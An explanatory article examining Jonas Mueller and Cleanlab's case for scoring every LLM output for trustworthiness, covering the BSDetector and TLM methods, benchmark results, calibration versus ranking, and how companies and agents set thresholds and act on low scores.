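# Jonas Mueller's argument that uncertainty scoring makes LLM outputs reliable

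## What Mueller argues and where the argument comes from

A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text by predicting likely next words, and some of what it writes is plausible but wrong. Jonas Mueller, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the company Cleanlab and was its chief scientist, argues that such errors will never disappear, so businesses should manage them one output at a time. He argues that every output should have a trust score, a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the output is more likely to be correct. A company can then use high-scoring outputs as is, and flag low-scoring ones, pass them to a person, regenerate them or withhold them. This gives people who rely on the model a fair idea of where its mistakes are, though it still makes them.

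Mueller has made this argument in research papers and posts written with colleagues at Cleanlab, which sold the scores. Searches turn up no talk or interview by Mueller on the subject, so the record consists of those joint texts. Cleanlab's chief executive, Curtis Northcutt, made part of the same argument in the press release that launched the company's scoring product, the Trustworthy Language Model (TLM): "We'll always have some version of hallucinations" (Cleanlab, 2024).

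"Hallucination" usually means an output that is plausible but false or unsupported. Cleanlab's staff often use the word more broadly, for any incorrect output. For example, *Overcoming Hallucinations with the Trustworthy Language Model* (Athalye, Mueller and colleagues, 2024), the post that accompanied the launch, opens with ChatGPT finding two n's in "enter", which most people would call a miscount.

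Nobody at Cleanlab lays the argument out in numbered steps, but it needs four premises:

1. Language models will always make some errors.
2. In many business uses, an unnoticed error costs more than a missing answer.
3. Software can estimate the chance of error for each output without access to the model's insides.
4. Acting on that estimate can bring the error rate down to a chosen level.

The claims about persistent errors and about estimating them are empirical and can be tested. The claim about costs depends on the use. The claim about reaching a chosen error rate depends both on how good the scores are and on how many outputs a particular business can check or withhold.

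### The errors and their cost

The launch post claims that LLMs "will always exhibit" occasional hallucinations but offers no proof. Whether hallucination is inevitable in principle is a separate dispute. Mueller's argument requires only that the models companies use still err often enough to matter, and he has better evidence for that. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) tested five models on tasks where the model reads a document and fills in a fixed set of named fields. On a dataset of personal information with 56 categories to fill, OpenAI's GPT-5 got 97.9% of the fields right, but it got every field right in only 46% of the documents. Across the paper's four datasets, the share of documents without a single error ranged from 30% to 76% for GPT-5 and from 30% to 77% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Cleanlab built or corrected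 these datasets, and the errors include badly formatted values as well as invented ones, so the figures include more than hallucinations.

Their worked example shows how a reader can miss such a mistake. An invoice is dated February 12, 2024, and totals $1,530.00. The output has the right vendor and currency, but it gives the date as February 31 and adds fifty cents to the total. The record looks like any other. The scoring method gives the whole record a score of 0.18 and the date a score of 0.03.

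The launch post cites three public embarrassments to show the harm unnoticed errors can do. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds, and the airline had to pay. A federal judge fined a law firm whose lawyers had used ChatGPT to write a brief that cited invented sources. New York City's MyCity chatbot gave business owners wrong answers about local laws. In all three cases, it would have been safer for the software to answer "don't know" or refer the user to a person.

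The Air Canada case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chatbot may not have used a language model. Royle (2024) reports in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* that Jake Moffatt bought full-price tickets to travel to a grandmother's funeral because the chatbot had promised a partial refund afterwards under the airline's bereavement policy. The airline refused the refund and later had to compensate Moffatt. But an Air Canada spokesperson told Fortune that the chatbot "did not use AI" and that its technology predated systems like ChatGPT. Fortune published this nine days before the launch post described the same chatbot as hallucinating. If the airline is right, the case still illustrates what a wrong automated answer can cost, but it is not evidence about language models.

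The premise about costs also fails for some uses. Raza Habib, co-founder of the AI company Humanloop, told the same Fortune event that models meant to produce new ideas should propose "things that are weird and novel", with some filter afterwards. A bad suggestion does little harm to a person brainstorming product names, who might miss a good one if software withheld everything doubtful. Mueller mostly writes about other kinds of work. Chen and Mueller (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness*, recommend using the extra computation in "high-stakes applications", and the later examples are refunds, insurance claims, compliance checks and financial documents.

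### Ten scored answers

In an invented example of estimating the chance of error, a chatbot answers ten questions, a scoring system rates each answer, and someone then checks all ten by hand.

| Trust score | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |

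Discrimination is how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones, regardless of their absolute values. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. The six right and four wrong answers here make 24 pairs, and the right answer scores higher in 23 of them. The exception pairs the right answer at 0.90 with the wrong one at 0.91. The AUROC is therefore 23/24, or about 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

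Calibration is how closely scores match the frequency of correct answers. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. The same ten scores are poorly calibrated. They average 0.91, which would mean about nine correct answers, but only six are correct. The three answers scored between 0.82 and 0.86 are all wrong.

The difference matters when the company picks a threshold, the score below which it won't use an answer as it stands. If it picked 0.7 because that sounds cautious, all ten answers would go out, including four errors. If it first checked a sample and set the threshold at 0.92, five answers would go out, all correct, and a person would review the other five and find the four errors. Good calibration without discrimination wouldn't help the company decide which answers to check. A system that gave every answer 0.6 would match the frequency of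 correct answers exactly but have an AUROC of 0.5.

Strictly, a "chance of error" is a calibrated probability, but Mueller and colleagues have mostly measured how well their scores rank answers. Chen and Mueller put their main experiment under a heading about calibration but report AUROC, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.95 across four sets of questions and two OpenAI models. The launch post advertises "better-calibrated" scores and supports this with AUROC and the error rate among the highest-scoring answers, both of which depend only on the order of the scores. Goh and Mueller are more careful, saying that they are concerned with detecting errors and setting calibration aside. Cleanlab's *Quickstart* warns that the overall size of the scores may differ between applications and tells users to choose a threshold for each. The premise is therefore best read as a claim that software can rank outputs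 by risk. A company still has to check some of its own outputs to learn what a given score means in its application.

Even ranking has limits that no threshold will remove. In MIT Technology Review's *Chatbot answers are all made up*, which covered the launch, Nick McKenna, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, was optimistic about the approach but doubted it would be perfect, because hallucinations "can creep in very subtly". An error that gets a high score looks safer than it would with no score.

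The claim about reaching a chosen error rate is in one sense trivially true, because a company with accurate reviewers can get to zero errors by reviewing every answer, whatever the scores are. Better scores reduce the number of answers it has to review. In the launch post's test on SVAMP, a set of elementary arithmetic word problems, a team using TLM scores could bring GPT-4's errors close to zero by inspecting about 20% of the answers. It would have to inspect nearly 40% using the model's own word probabilities, and nearly 90% using the model's ratings of its own answers. GPT-4 got 90.7% of these problems right, so even with a perfect ranking, a person would have had to review about 9% of the answers.

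That floor matters for the most ambitious figure in the literature, Goh and Mueller's claim that trust scores let teams handle 1–5% of cases by hand while automation reliably covers the rest. The figure describes their clients' workflows. It can't hold for their own benchmark, where even the best model on the easiest dataset made at least one error in 23% of the documents. Reviewing 5% of the dataset's documents would miss most of the faulty ones, however good the ranking. Trust scores make a fairly accurate system much safer, but a system that is wrong a third of the time still needs a lot of human review.

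### Vague questions and missing knowledge

An output can be doubtful for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the request. For example, someone may ask what time "the game" starts when several answers would fit. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, such as an event that never appeared in its training data. The distinction is older than Cleanlab and common outside it. In *Quantifying and Estimating Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs through Iterative Prompting*, Ilja Kuzborskij of Google DeepMind ties epistemic uncertainty to a lack of knowledge about facts or language, and aleatoric uncertainty to inherent randomness, such as several valid answers.

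According to Athalye and colleagues, the two popular ways of scoring an output, asking the model to rate itself and using its word probabilities, capture only aleatoric uncertainty, and TLM adds epistemic uncertainty. TLM had the higher AUROC on all five of their question sets, but that result is about catching errors in general and doesn't isolate the cause. A single score also doesn't show which kind of uncertainty is present, so the user can't tell whether to clarify a vague question or to consult a person or a document because the model lacks the knowledge. Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* cautions that a correct answer may score low if the model would probably get similar questions wrong, and that an open-ended request may score low because it has no single correct answer.

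### From label errors to agents

Mueller came to language models from supervised learning, where researchers had worked for years on the problem of untrustworthy predictions. Chen and Mueller treat hallucination as a new form of this problem. A supervised model learns from labelled examples and will then make a prediction for any input, even one unlike anything it has seen. The older remedy was uncertainty estimation. One common method, the deep ensemble, trains several neural networks for the same task and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. In 2020, Mueller co-wrote a paper with Siddhartha Jain, Ge Liu and David Gifford on making the networks in such ensembles more diverse to improve the uncertainty estimates.

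Mueller took a doctorate at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, then worked as a senior scientist at Amazon Web Services on tools that automate the building of machine-learning models. In 2021 Mueller, Northcutt and Anish Athalye founded Cleanlab and published a paper on label errors, which are wrong answers in the datasets researchers use to train and test models. Cleanlab's method found suspect labels by comparing the outputs of a range of models trained on the data. MIT Technology Review described TLM as the same basic idea applied to chatbots, with disagreement between outputs again taken as a sign that something is wrong.

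The older methods did not carry over directly because they needed the training data, the model's internal probabilities, the freedom to change how it was trained, or a set of labelled examples for adjusting the scores. In 2023, a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic typically had none of these, only an interface that takes text in and gives text back. Chen and Mueller concluded that a method for such "black-box" models can use only their inputs and outputs. Their BSDetector prompts the model repeatedly and combines the consistency of its answers with the model's rating of its own answer. Their paper also already makes the practical half of the argument, that when the score is low, one can ask a human, send the question to another provider's model, or just reply "I don't know".

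This research became a commercial service, TLM, on April 25, 2024. The launch post added the public cases of harm and the example of a customer-service chatbot that answers the 80% of questions it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. In 2025 the work moved on to agents, systems in which a language model works through a task in several steps and often calls other software. Chen and Mueller had named agent frameworks as a possible use two years earlier. Plushcap, a site that tracks company blogs, dates Gordon Lim and Mueller's study of trust scoring in five agent designs to September 24, 2025.

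In January 2026 Handshake, a hiring platform for graduates that had expanded into labelling data for AI developers, bought Cleanlab. Temkin (2026), in *AI data labeler Handshake buys Cleanlab, an acquisition target of multiple others*, reported that it did so mainly to acquire talent. Northcutt (2026), in *Letter from the CEO*, told customers that reliability was still their biggest problem in AI and that the team would now work on it "upstream", through better training data. Mueller became a director of AI research at Handshake, working on data and evaluations. Goh and Mueller's paper came out in March, after the sale, with Cleanlab as both authors' affiliation. It makes the case for scoring every output as firmly as anything before it, so the new job is not evidence that Mueller changed his mind.

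Northcutt's letter does not mention TLM, which now exists in two forms. Cleanlab created a public repository for the code, Cleanlab's *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* (2025), on December 17, 2025, under the permissive Apache-2.0 licence, and anyone with an account at a model provider can run it. In the summer of 2026 Cleanlab also still offered a hosted service, with a free trial followed by payment per token (the unit of text by which providers usually charge), according to its documentation. The two versions may score responses differently. Cleanlab's *Check every response generated by AI*, the hosted version's product page, lists "proprietary" methods for both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as part of the score, so a benchmark result for the paid service does not necessarily apply to the free code.

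## How to compute a trust score and test it

Chen and Mueller published the full method for BSDetector, so anyone can trace every step in computing a trust score. The score combines the consistency of the model's answers with the model's rating of its own answer.

### BSDetector step by step

Suppose a library shelf holds 48 books, the library lends out a quarter of them, and 6 come back. Someone asks a model how many books are on the shelf now, and it correctly answers 42. BSDetector computes a score for that answer without changing it. In the experiments, Chen and Mueller generated the original answer at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words.

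The software then asks the question five more times at temperature 1, the highest OpenAI allowed, and adds an instruction to explain the reasoning step by step before answering. These changes are meant to vary the output, so that an uncertain model should give different answers. Raising the temperature further would eventually produce nonsense, so Chen and Mueller varied the prompt as well. They also tried adding made-up context and asking the model to play a persona, but step-by-step reasoning worked best. In the library example, three of the new answers are 42, and the other two are 36 because they leave out the returned books.

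Next, the software compares each new answer with the original in two ways:

- A small separate model estimates the probability that the two answers contradict each other. The score *s* is 1 minus that probability. The software runs the comparison in both orders and averages the results, since the order can affect the estimate.
- The indicator *r* is 1 if the two answers match exactly and 0 if they don't.

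The contradiction score *s* lets differently worded answers count as agreement. But the small model is unreliable on one-word answers, so the method also uses the exact-match score *r*. The combined score is *o* = 0.8*s* + 0.2*r*, and the consistency score *O* is the average of the five values of *o*.

For the second check, the software shows the model its original answer and asks it to rate that answer as "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure". It then asks again, with the words "Are you really sure". The software counts "correct" as 1, "incorrect" as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5, and averages the scores to get *S*. Chen and Mueller used multiple choice because models asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 tended to give scores above 90 regardless of the answer.

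The trust score is *C* = 0.7*O* + 0.3*S*. Raising the first weight makes the score depend more on consistency and less on the self-rating. (The paper's remark about this weight has it the other way round.)

In the library example, if the three matching answers each have *s* = 0.95 and *r* = 1, then *o* = 0.96 for each. If the two contradicting answers each have *s* = 0.10 and *r* = 0, then *o* = 0.08 for each. Then *O* = (3 × 0.96 + 2 × 0.08) / 5 = 0.608. If the model first answers "correct" and then "not sure", *S* = 0.75. The trust score is 0.7 × 0.608 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.65. Computing the score takes eight calls to the model instead of one, and five of them are longer than usual because they include the reasoning.

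### Errors that repeat

The method is weakest when the model makes the same error every time. Suppose a model has learned the wrong year for a minor battle. All five new answers give that same wrong year, each with *s* = 0.95 and *r* = 1, so *O* = 0.96. If the model also calls the answer correct both times, the trust score is 0.97, about as high as a right answer could get. If it calls the answer incorrect both times, the score is still 0.67, which is higher than the score for the correct library answer.

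Chen and Mueller write that a model might consistently produce the same nonsensical answer, and they offer the self-rating as a way to catch it. A company with a threshold of 0.8 would stop the wrong year if the model rated it incorrect. But the self-rating carries only 30% of the weight, and it comes from the same model that got the year wrong. If the model repeats the error and then rates it correct, no threshold can separate that answer from a right one. Taking more samples wouldn't help, since they would give the same year.

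### The 2023 results

Chen and Mueller tested BSDetector on four sets of questions with known answers. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school maths problems, CSQA has multiple-choice commonsense questions, and TriviaQA has trivia questions. For TriviaQA they also checked the model's answers by hand, because the official list doesn't include every valid answer. The AUROC scores below measure how well each method ranked GPT-3.5's right answers above its wrong ones.

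| Question set | Repeated sampling | Self-rating | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.951 |
| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.817 |

BSDetector performed best on every set. The repeated-sampling baseline leaves out the step-by-step instruction, the exact match and the self-rating, and it still performed worse when Chen and Mueller gave it twice as many samples. Using ten samples instead of five in BSDetector made little difference except on CSQA, where the AUROC rose to 0.802.

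Removing the step-by-step instruction lowered BSDetector's AUROC from 0.951 to 0.837 on GSM8K, but only from 0.817 to 0.792 on TriviaQA, where the questions need less reasoning. The instruction probably helps because the original answer was generated without it, so on a maths problem the software compares one quick answer with five that were worked out step by step.

BSDetector's method of comparing answers was the best of those tested on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, CSQA, it had an AUROC of 0.769, while measuring how many words two answers share gave 0.857. CSQA answers are short choices from a list, and the contradiction model is least reliable on this kind of text.

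The score can also help choose between answers. Chen and Mueller had GPT-3.5 produce five candidates for each question and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 47.5% to 69.4%, at ten times the computation. It rose less on other benchmarks, by 6.7 percentage points on SVAMP, 2.5 on TriviaQA and 0.5 on CSQA. They compare these figures only with the accuracy of the single original answer. Chen and Mueller cite as their inspiration an older technique, self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several step-by-step answers, but they don't test it here. A majority vote might have achieved much of the GSM8K gain.

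They also tried the method on LLM-as-a-judge, the practice of having one model grade another's output. GPT-4 graded trivia answers from an older OpenAI model, and 83.7% of its grades were correct. Having people regrade the answers whose grades had the lowest trust scores improved the overall grading more than having them regrade the same number at random. In a second test, Chen and Mueller dropped the 20% of grades with the lowest scores, without any regrading, and the average of the rest came closer to the average human grade.

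### What TLM adds

TLM kept both of BSDetector's checks. According to Cleanlab's product page, it also uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it wrote, which BSDetector did not use. Cleanlab's documented settings still let users adjust the older checks by changing the number of consistency samples, how the software compares answers and whether it asks for a self-rating.

The product page doesn't describe its "proprietary" methods, and it isn't clear whether the free code includes them. Cleanlab's introduction to that code links to the BSDetector paper and refers only generally to "uncertainty estimation techniques." The other ingredients are also available in UQLM, a free software package from the healthcare company CVS Health. According to PyData's *UQLM* (2025), a conference talk by the company's staff, the package combines consistency, word probabilities and LLM judges,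 and lets users tune the combination.

TLM can also explain a low score. In an example from Cleanlab's documentation page *Advanced Usage*, a model supplies an ISBN for R.F. Kuang's novel *Katabasis*, and TLM scores the answer at 0.41. According to the explanation, the number belongs to another of Kuang's books and *Katabasis* "does not appear to be a known book". But Kuang published *Katabasis* in 2025. The low score may be right, but the explanation shows that a model's check on an answer can be limited by the same gap in knowledge as the answer.

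Athalye and colleagues reported the first TLM results in April 2024, using GPT-4. In September 2024, Goh, Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with newer models in *Automatically detecting LLM hallucinations with models like GPT-4o and Claude*. The table compares the AUROC of TLM with that of word probabilities alone. ARC is a set of school science questions, and in Diagnosis the model must match a patient's description of symptoms to a condition.

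| Question set | GPT-4, word probabilities | GPT-4, TLM | GPT-4o, word probabilities | GPT-4o, TLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.704 | 0.812 | 0.640 | 0.817 |
| ARC | 0.755 | 0.861 | 0.815 | 0.850 |
| SVAMP | 0.943 | 0.973 | 0.612 | 0.788 |
| GSM8K | 0.883 | 0.994 | 0.424 | 0.659 |
| Diagnosis | 0.614 | 0.711 | 0.730 | 0.722 |

With GPT-4, TLM ranked right GSM8K answers above wrong ones almost perfectly. On Diagnosis, where a mistake could do more harm, the wrong answer would score higher in nearly three out of ten pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In one example from the launch post, GPT-4 mistook a description of dengue for migraine, and TLM caught the error by giving the answer a score of 0.221.

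With GPT-4o, TLM's AUROC on GSM8K fell from near-perfect to 0.659, and word probabilities did worse than chance. Goh and colleagues don't explain the drop. They conclude that TLM consistently beat the other methods across all datasets and models, but their tables contain exceptions. Word probabilities did slightly better than TLM on Diagnosis with GPT-4o. With GPT-4o mini, 84.2% of the GSM8K answers were correct among the 80% that the model itself rated highest, compared with 82.1% among the 80% that TLM rated highest. TLM was still the best method in most of the tests, but its performance varied a great deal between models, so a company that changes its model can't assume that the scores will remain as good.

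TLM can also pick the best of several answers, as BSDetector did. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K from 46.5% to 55.6%. On the other four datasets, accuracy rose by one percentage point or less.

### The claim about epistemic uncertainty

Athalye and colleagues' results don't fit their claim that word probabilities capture only aleatoric uncertainty, the kind that comes from the request. They chose questions with a single correct answer, so vague requests should account for few of the errors. If word probabilities captured only vagueness, they should have scored little better than chance, but they scored 0.943 on SVAMP with GPT-4.

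The claim that TLM adds epistemic uncertainty is hard to test while its proprietary methods remain undescribed. A good test would compare TLM's scores on vague questions with its scores on clear questions about things missing from the training data. Cleanlab's documentation says that a score may be low because the text is unlike the model's training data, but outsiders can't see the training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so TLM would have to infer this indirectly. The part of the method that Chen and Mueller published can miss epistemic uncertainty altogether. If the model gives the same wrong year for the battle five times, the matching answers don't reveal the gap in its knowledge.

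*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the distinction is too crude for language models, because the two kinds of uncertainty mix as a model writes one word after another. It classifies uncertainty by where it enters: the input, the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), the word probabilities, or the process of picking words from those probabilities. Under this classification, BSDetector measures only the last kind. Uncertainty in the parameters is the closest to epistemic uncertainty, and every method in the survey that measures it needs access to the model's internals.

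### An independent comparison

In the same June 2026 study, Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods of estimating uncertainty, including BSDetector but not TLM. They used four small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with roughly one to four billion parameters each, and also ran seven of the methods on the much larger DeepSeek-V3. The tasks were TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

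When the small models answered without reasoning, BSDetector ranked in the third tier on an average of seven measures. The methods Deg and EigV came first. Both compare all the sampled answers with one another and don't ask the model to rate itself. When the models reasoned before answering, the result depended heavily on the task. The table gives the AUROC for BSDetector and then for EigV.

| Model | GSM8K | TriviaQA | HumanEval |
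|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.71 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.89 / 0.82 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.52 / 0.60 |

On GSM8K, BSDetector had the highest AUROC of any method for all four models. On TriviaQA, it was far behind EigV, and with the Llama models it was barely better than chance. On HumanEval, it was close to chance for every model. Two correct programs can look quite different, so comparing their text probably reveals little about whether either works. TLM has a separate setting for code.

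These are weak models, and BSDetector depends partly on a model's ability to judge its own answers. Ou and colleagues found that it worked better with Qwen3 than with Llama 3.2, and better with the larger model in each family. The poor trivia results may therefore not carry over to stronger models. With GPT-3.5, BSDetector had reached an AUROC of 0.817 on TriviaQA in 2023. But the results with DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning, give only mixed support for the idea that stronger models do better. BSDetector had the highest AUROC of the seven methods on GSM8K, at 0.81, and on TriviaQA, at only 0.58. On HumanEval it scored 0.45.

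### Whether 0.8 means 80%

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the results above can't show that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. BSDetector's score is a weighted average of agreement and self-rating, with weights that Chen and Mueller fixed in advance, and nothing in the formula ties it to how often answers are correct. Cleanlab warns users not to compare the size of TLM scores across its five quality settings, because the range may differ slightly, and says that only the ranking remains comparable. The same page shows TLM giving 0.96 to the answer that 1 and 1 make 2, which would mean a 4% chance of error if the score were a probability.

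Ou and colleagues measured BSDetector's calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by score and averages the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct answers. When Qwen3-4B reasoned through GSM8K, the average gap was about 6 percentage points, so the scores were fairly close to real probabilities. With the same model on TriviaQA, it was 29 points. When Qwen3-1.7B answered TriviaQA questions without reasoning, the gap was 57 points, even though the AUROC was a respectable 0.72. Most rival methods were still worse calibrated than BSDetector when the models answered without reasoning, and it ranked among the best four.

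## Setting a threshold and acting on low scores, in company systems and AI agents

Because a score of 0.8 doesn't reliably mean an 80% chance of being right, a company has to find its threshold on its own data. It first decides what error rate it can tolerate. It then collects answers from real use, has people mark each one right or wrong, and looks for a threshold that keeps errors within that limit. Then it decides what to do with answers that score lower.

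Suppose a chatbot has answered 1,000 questions, and reviewers find 100 wrong answers. The company is considering a score threshold that flags 80 of the wrong answers and 120 of the 900 right ones. The other 800 answers go out, and 20 of them (2.5%) are wrong. Later, customers start asking harder questions and the number of wrong answers doubles. The table is based on the assumption that the threshold still flags 80% of the wrong answers and about 13% of the right ones.

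| | Original questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Right answers flagged | 120 | 107 |
| Answers sent out | 800 | 733 |
| Errors among those sent out | 20 (2.5%) | 40 (5.5%) |

A company with a 5% limit would now exceed it, although the scores work as well as before. Reviewers might not notice, because their queue grows only from 200 answers to 267, so the company would have to keep checking a sample of the answers that pass.

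The size of the labelled sample also affects how precisely the company can estimate the error rate. Finding 20 errors in 800 answers is consistent with a true error rate from about 1.6% to 3.8%. If the company had labelled only 100 answers and found 2 errors among the 80 that passed, the range would be from under 1% to almost 9%.

Published thresholds can't replace this work because they differ widely. Cleanlab generally treats scores below 0.7 as low and scores above 0.9 as high, but says that this depends on the use. NVIDIA's *Cleanlab Integration*, a guide to using TLM with NVIDIA's software for restricting chatbots, gives a default threshold of 0.6. *Prevent Hallucinated Responses from any AI Agent*, by Mueller's colleagues Lim and Kong (2025), recommends acting on any score below 0.9.

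One of Lim and Kong's examples shows how much the choice of threshold matters. A traveller asks an airline's support agent whether there is a health advisory in Basel. The agent looks up travel advisories, finds a general warning about petty crime in Switzerland, and tells the traveller that there is a health advisory. TLM scores the answer at 0.72, so it would reach the traveller at a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, but not at 0.8 or 0.9.

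### What happens below the threshold

Escalation gives the customer a real answer if someone is free and knows more than the model. A stock reply such as "I'm not sure" is much cheaper, but it also replaces some correct answers. In the original example, it would replace 200 answers, 120 of them correct.

When nobody is available to take over, Athalye and colleagues suggest at least marking the doubtful answer. NVIDIA's sample code uses the warning "Don't place much confidence in this response". If a company shows the answer along with the warning, all 100 errors still reach customers. The warning appears on 80 of those errors and on 120 right answers, and it helps only if people act on it.

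Regeneration needs no staff. The software prompts the model for another output, with a note that the last one looked untrustworthy and usually an explanation. This can correct an occasional error, but it is less likely to help when the model makes the same error every time.

Cleanlab's tutorial *Improving LangGraph prebuilt Agents via Trustworthiness Scoring* shows regeneration working well and badly. It uses a threshold of 0.8 and cancels low-scoring tool calls (requests to other software) before they run. In one test, a deliberately faulty tool returns the claim that "sf" is in Germany. The agent repeats this, gets a low score, and on the second attempt says that SF usually means San Francisco.

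In another test, a tool returns a placeholder figure of $100 for the 2022 revenue of the chipmaker AMD. The agent's first answer repeats the figure and gets a low score. Its second answer adds the warning a user would need, that the figure seems far too low for a company with revenues in the billions, but it also scores below 0.8. The third answer just asks the user for more details, and passes. The only answer that warned the user about the figure therefore failed the threshold, although the tutorial concludes that the agent will tell the user the figure is untrustworthy.

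### Review queues and document processing

Many companies use trust scores to decide which outputs an employee should check. In Athalye and colleagues' SVAMP test, a team using TLM could get close to zero errors by reviewing about 20% of the answers, and nearly half of those answers would contain an error. With the model's word probabilities, the team would have to review about four answers to find each error, and with the model's self-ratings it would do little better than checking in random order. SVAMP consists of elementary maths problems, on which TLM ranked answers unusually well. TLM would save the team much less reviewing on the medical questions in the same study.

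The launch post also quotes a customer, Steven Gawthorpe of Berkeley Research Group, who says trust scores allow the firm to automate 80% of several workflows that people used to check. The post gives no error rate for the automated part, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the firm lost, if any.

*Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* (Goh and Mueller, 2025), a post that preceded their 2026 paper, compared ways of finding errors when models fill in named fields from a document. Five models from OpenAI and Google produced the outputs on four datasets. TLM and the LLM judges it was compared with all used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score the outputs.

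TLM was best at ranking faulty documents for all five models on all four datasets. The quality of word probabilities varied widely between models, and they weren't available for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. TLM was also best at finding individual wrong fields. Asking a judge about each field separately worked better than asking about all the fields at once, but it used more computation than TLM. Some of Cleanlab's customers hit their providers' usage limits when they tried it on financial documents with more than 50 fields.

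Scores for individual fields also save reviewers time. In the invoice example, the low score for the whole record shows only that something is probably wrong. But the vendor and currency score 0.99 and 0.98, while the date and total both score below 0.2, so a reviewer can go straight to the two wrong fields.

Using a small model to check a larger one keeps the cost down, but this may work better for documents than for other tasks. The invoice is part of the prompt, so the smaller model only has to compare the output with the text. To check an answer to a trivia question, it would need to know the fact.

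The post's summary says that TLM detects errors with "25% greater precision/recall" than the alternatives. But the main results are AUROCs, which don't show how many errors a company would catch at a given threshold. The benchmark also doesn't test the post's projection that people would need to review only 1–5% of cases. That projection is more plausible for fields than for documents. On the personal-information dataset, a near-perfect ranking could put almost all of GPT-5's errors in the lowest-scoring 5% of fields, but a reviewer would still have to open more than half of the documents to correct them.

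### Final answers from five agent designs

Lim and Mueller (2025), in *Benchmarking real-time trust scoring across five AI Agent architectures*, tested trust scores on five agent designs that search for information before answering. (The post is dated August 20, 2025, five weeks before the date Plushcap lists.) The designs differ in how the model plans and reasons, and in whether its prompt includes worked examples. The test used a Salesforce benchmark whose questions often require an agent to combine facts from several sources. TLM scored only the final answer, and Lim and Mueller replaced any answer that scored below 0.8 with a non-answer.

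| Agent design | How it works | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Acts without written reasoning; no examples | 56.2% |
| ReAct (zero-shot) | Reasons before each action; no examples | 55.8% |
| PlanAct | Makes a full plan, then acts; examples | 24.5% |
| ReAct | Reasons before each action; examples | 15.7% |
| PlanReAct | Makes a plan, then reasons before each action; examples | 10.0% |

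An agent was asked where the music of the German band Die Rhöner Säuwäntzt came from. It answered that skiffle-blues began in the Rhön Mountains, but the style comes from the United States. TLM gave this wrong answer a low score of 0.325.

The table also shows that with PlanReAct, nine out of ten wrong answers scored at least 0.8 and got through. A threshold that removes most of one agent's errors may therefore remove almost none of another's, even when both answer the same questions. Lim and Mueller don't explain why the scores caught so much less in the designs with examples.

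These percentages don't count the correct answers that scored below 0.8 and so also became non-answers. The post's text doesn't give their number. According to the text, the agents could meet a 5% error limit, with a threshold chosen for each design, without giving up too much helpfulness. Lim and Mueller accept that trust scoring is a poor fit for a product that must always seem helpful, as they think consumer chatbots must.

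Their 5% limit on wrong answers is also a share of all questions, including those the agent doesn't answer, so more than 5% of the answers customers see can be wrong. If an agent withheld half of its answers and gave customers wrong answers to 5% of all questions, 10% of the answers they saw would be wrong.

### Scoring every message

An agent can cancel the wrong order before its final answer is scored, so Huang and Mueller (2025), in *Automated Hallucination Correction for AI Agents*, scored each of the agent's messages before the customer saw it or any tool ran. They used τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. To succeed, the agent has to use the right tools and give the customer the right information. The agent ran on GPT-5, and TLM again used GPT-4.1-mini.

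Huang and Mueller tried two ways of handling a low score. In one, the software passed the customer to a person as soon as any of the agent's messages fell below the threshold. In the other, the software had the agent rewrite the message using TLM's explanation of what seemed wrong, and kept the new version only if it scored higher. They report that trust scoring cut failures by up to 50%, but they don't say in the text which method achieved this.

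The failure rate for escalation counts only the customers who stayed with the agent. Suppose an agent serves 100 customers and fails 20 of them. If it escalates 40 customers, including 14 it would have failed, it fails 6 of the remaining 60, so the failure rate halves from 20% to 10%. But the company now needs staff for 40 conversations, 26 of which the agent would have handled well. The post's text doesn't give the number of escalations, and without it a lower failure rate is weak evidence that the system is worth using.

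The post also says that lower thresholds reduced failures more, "as expected". This is probably backwards. The software escalates a conversation when a score falls below the threshold, so lowering the threshold escalates fewer conversations and lets more low-scoring messages through. If the scores are any good, raising the threshold should reduce failures among the remaining customers.

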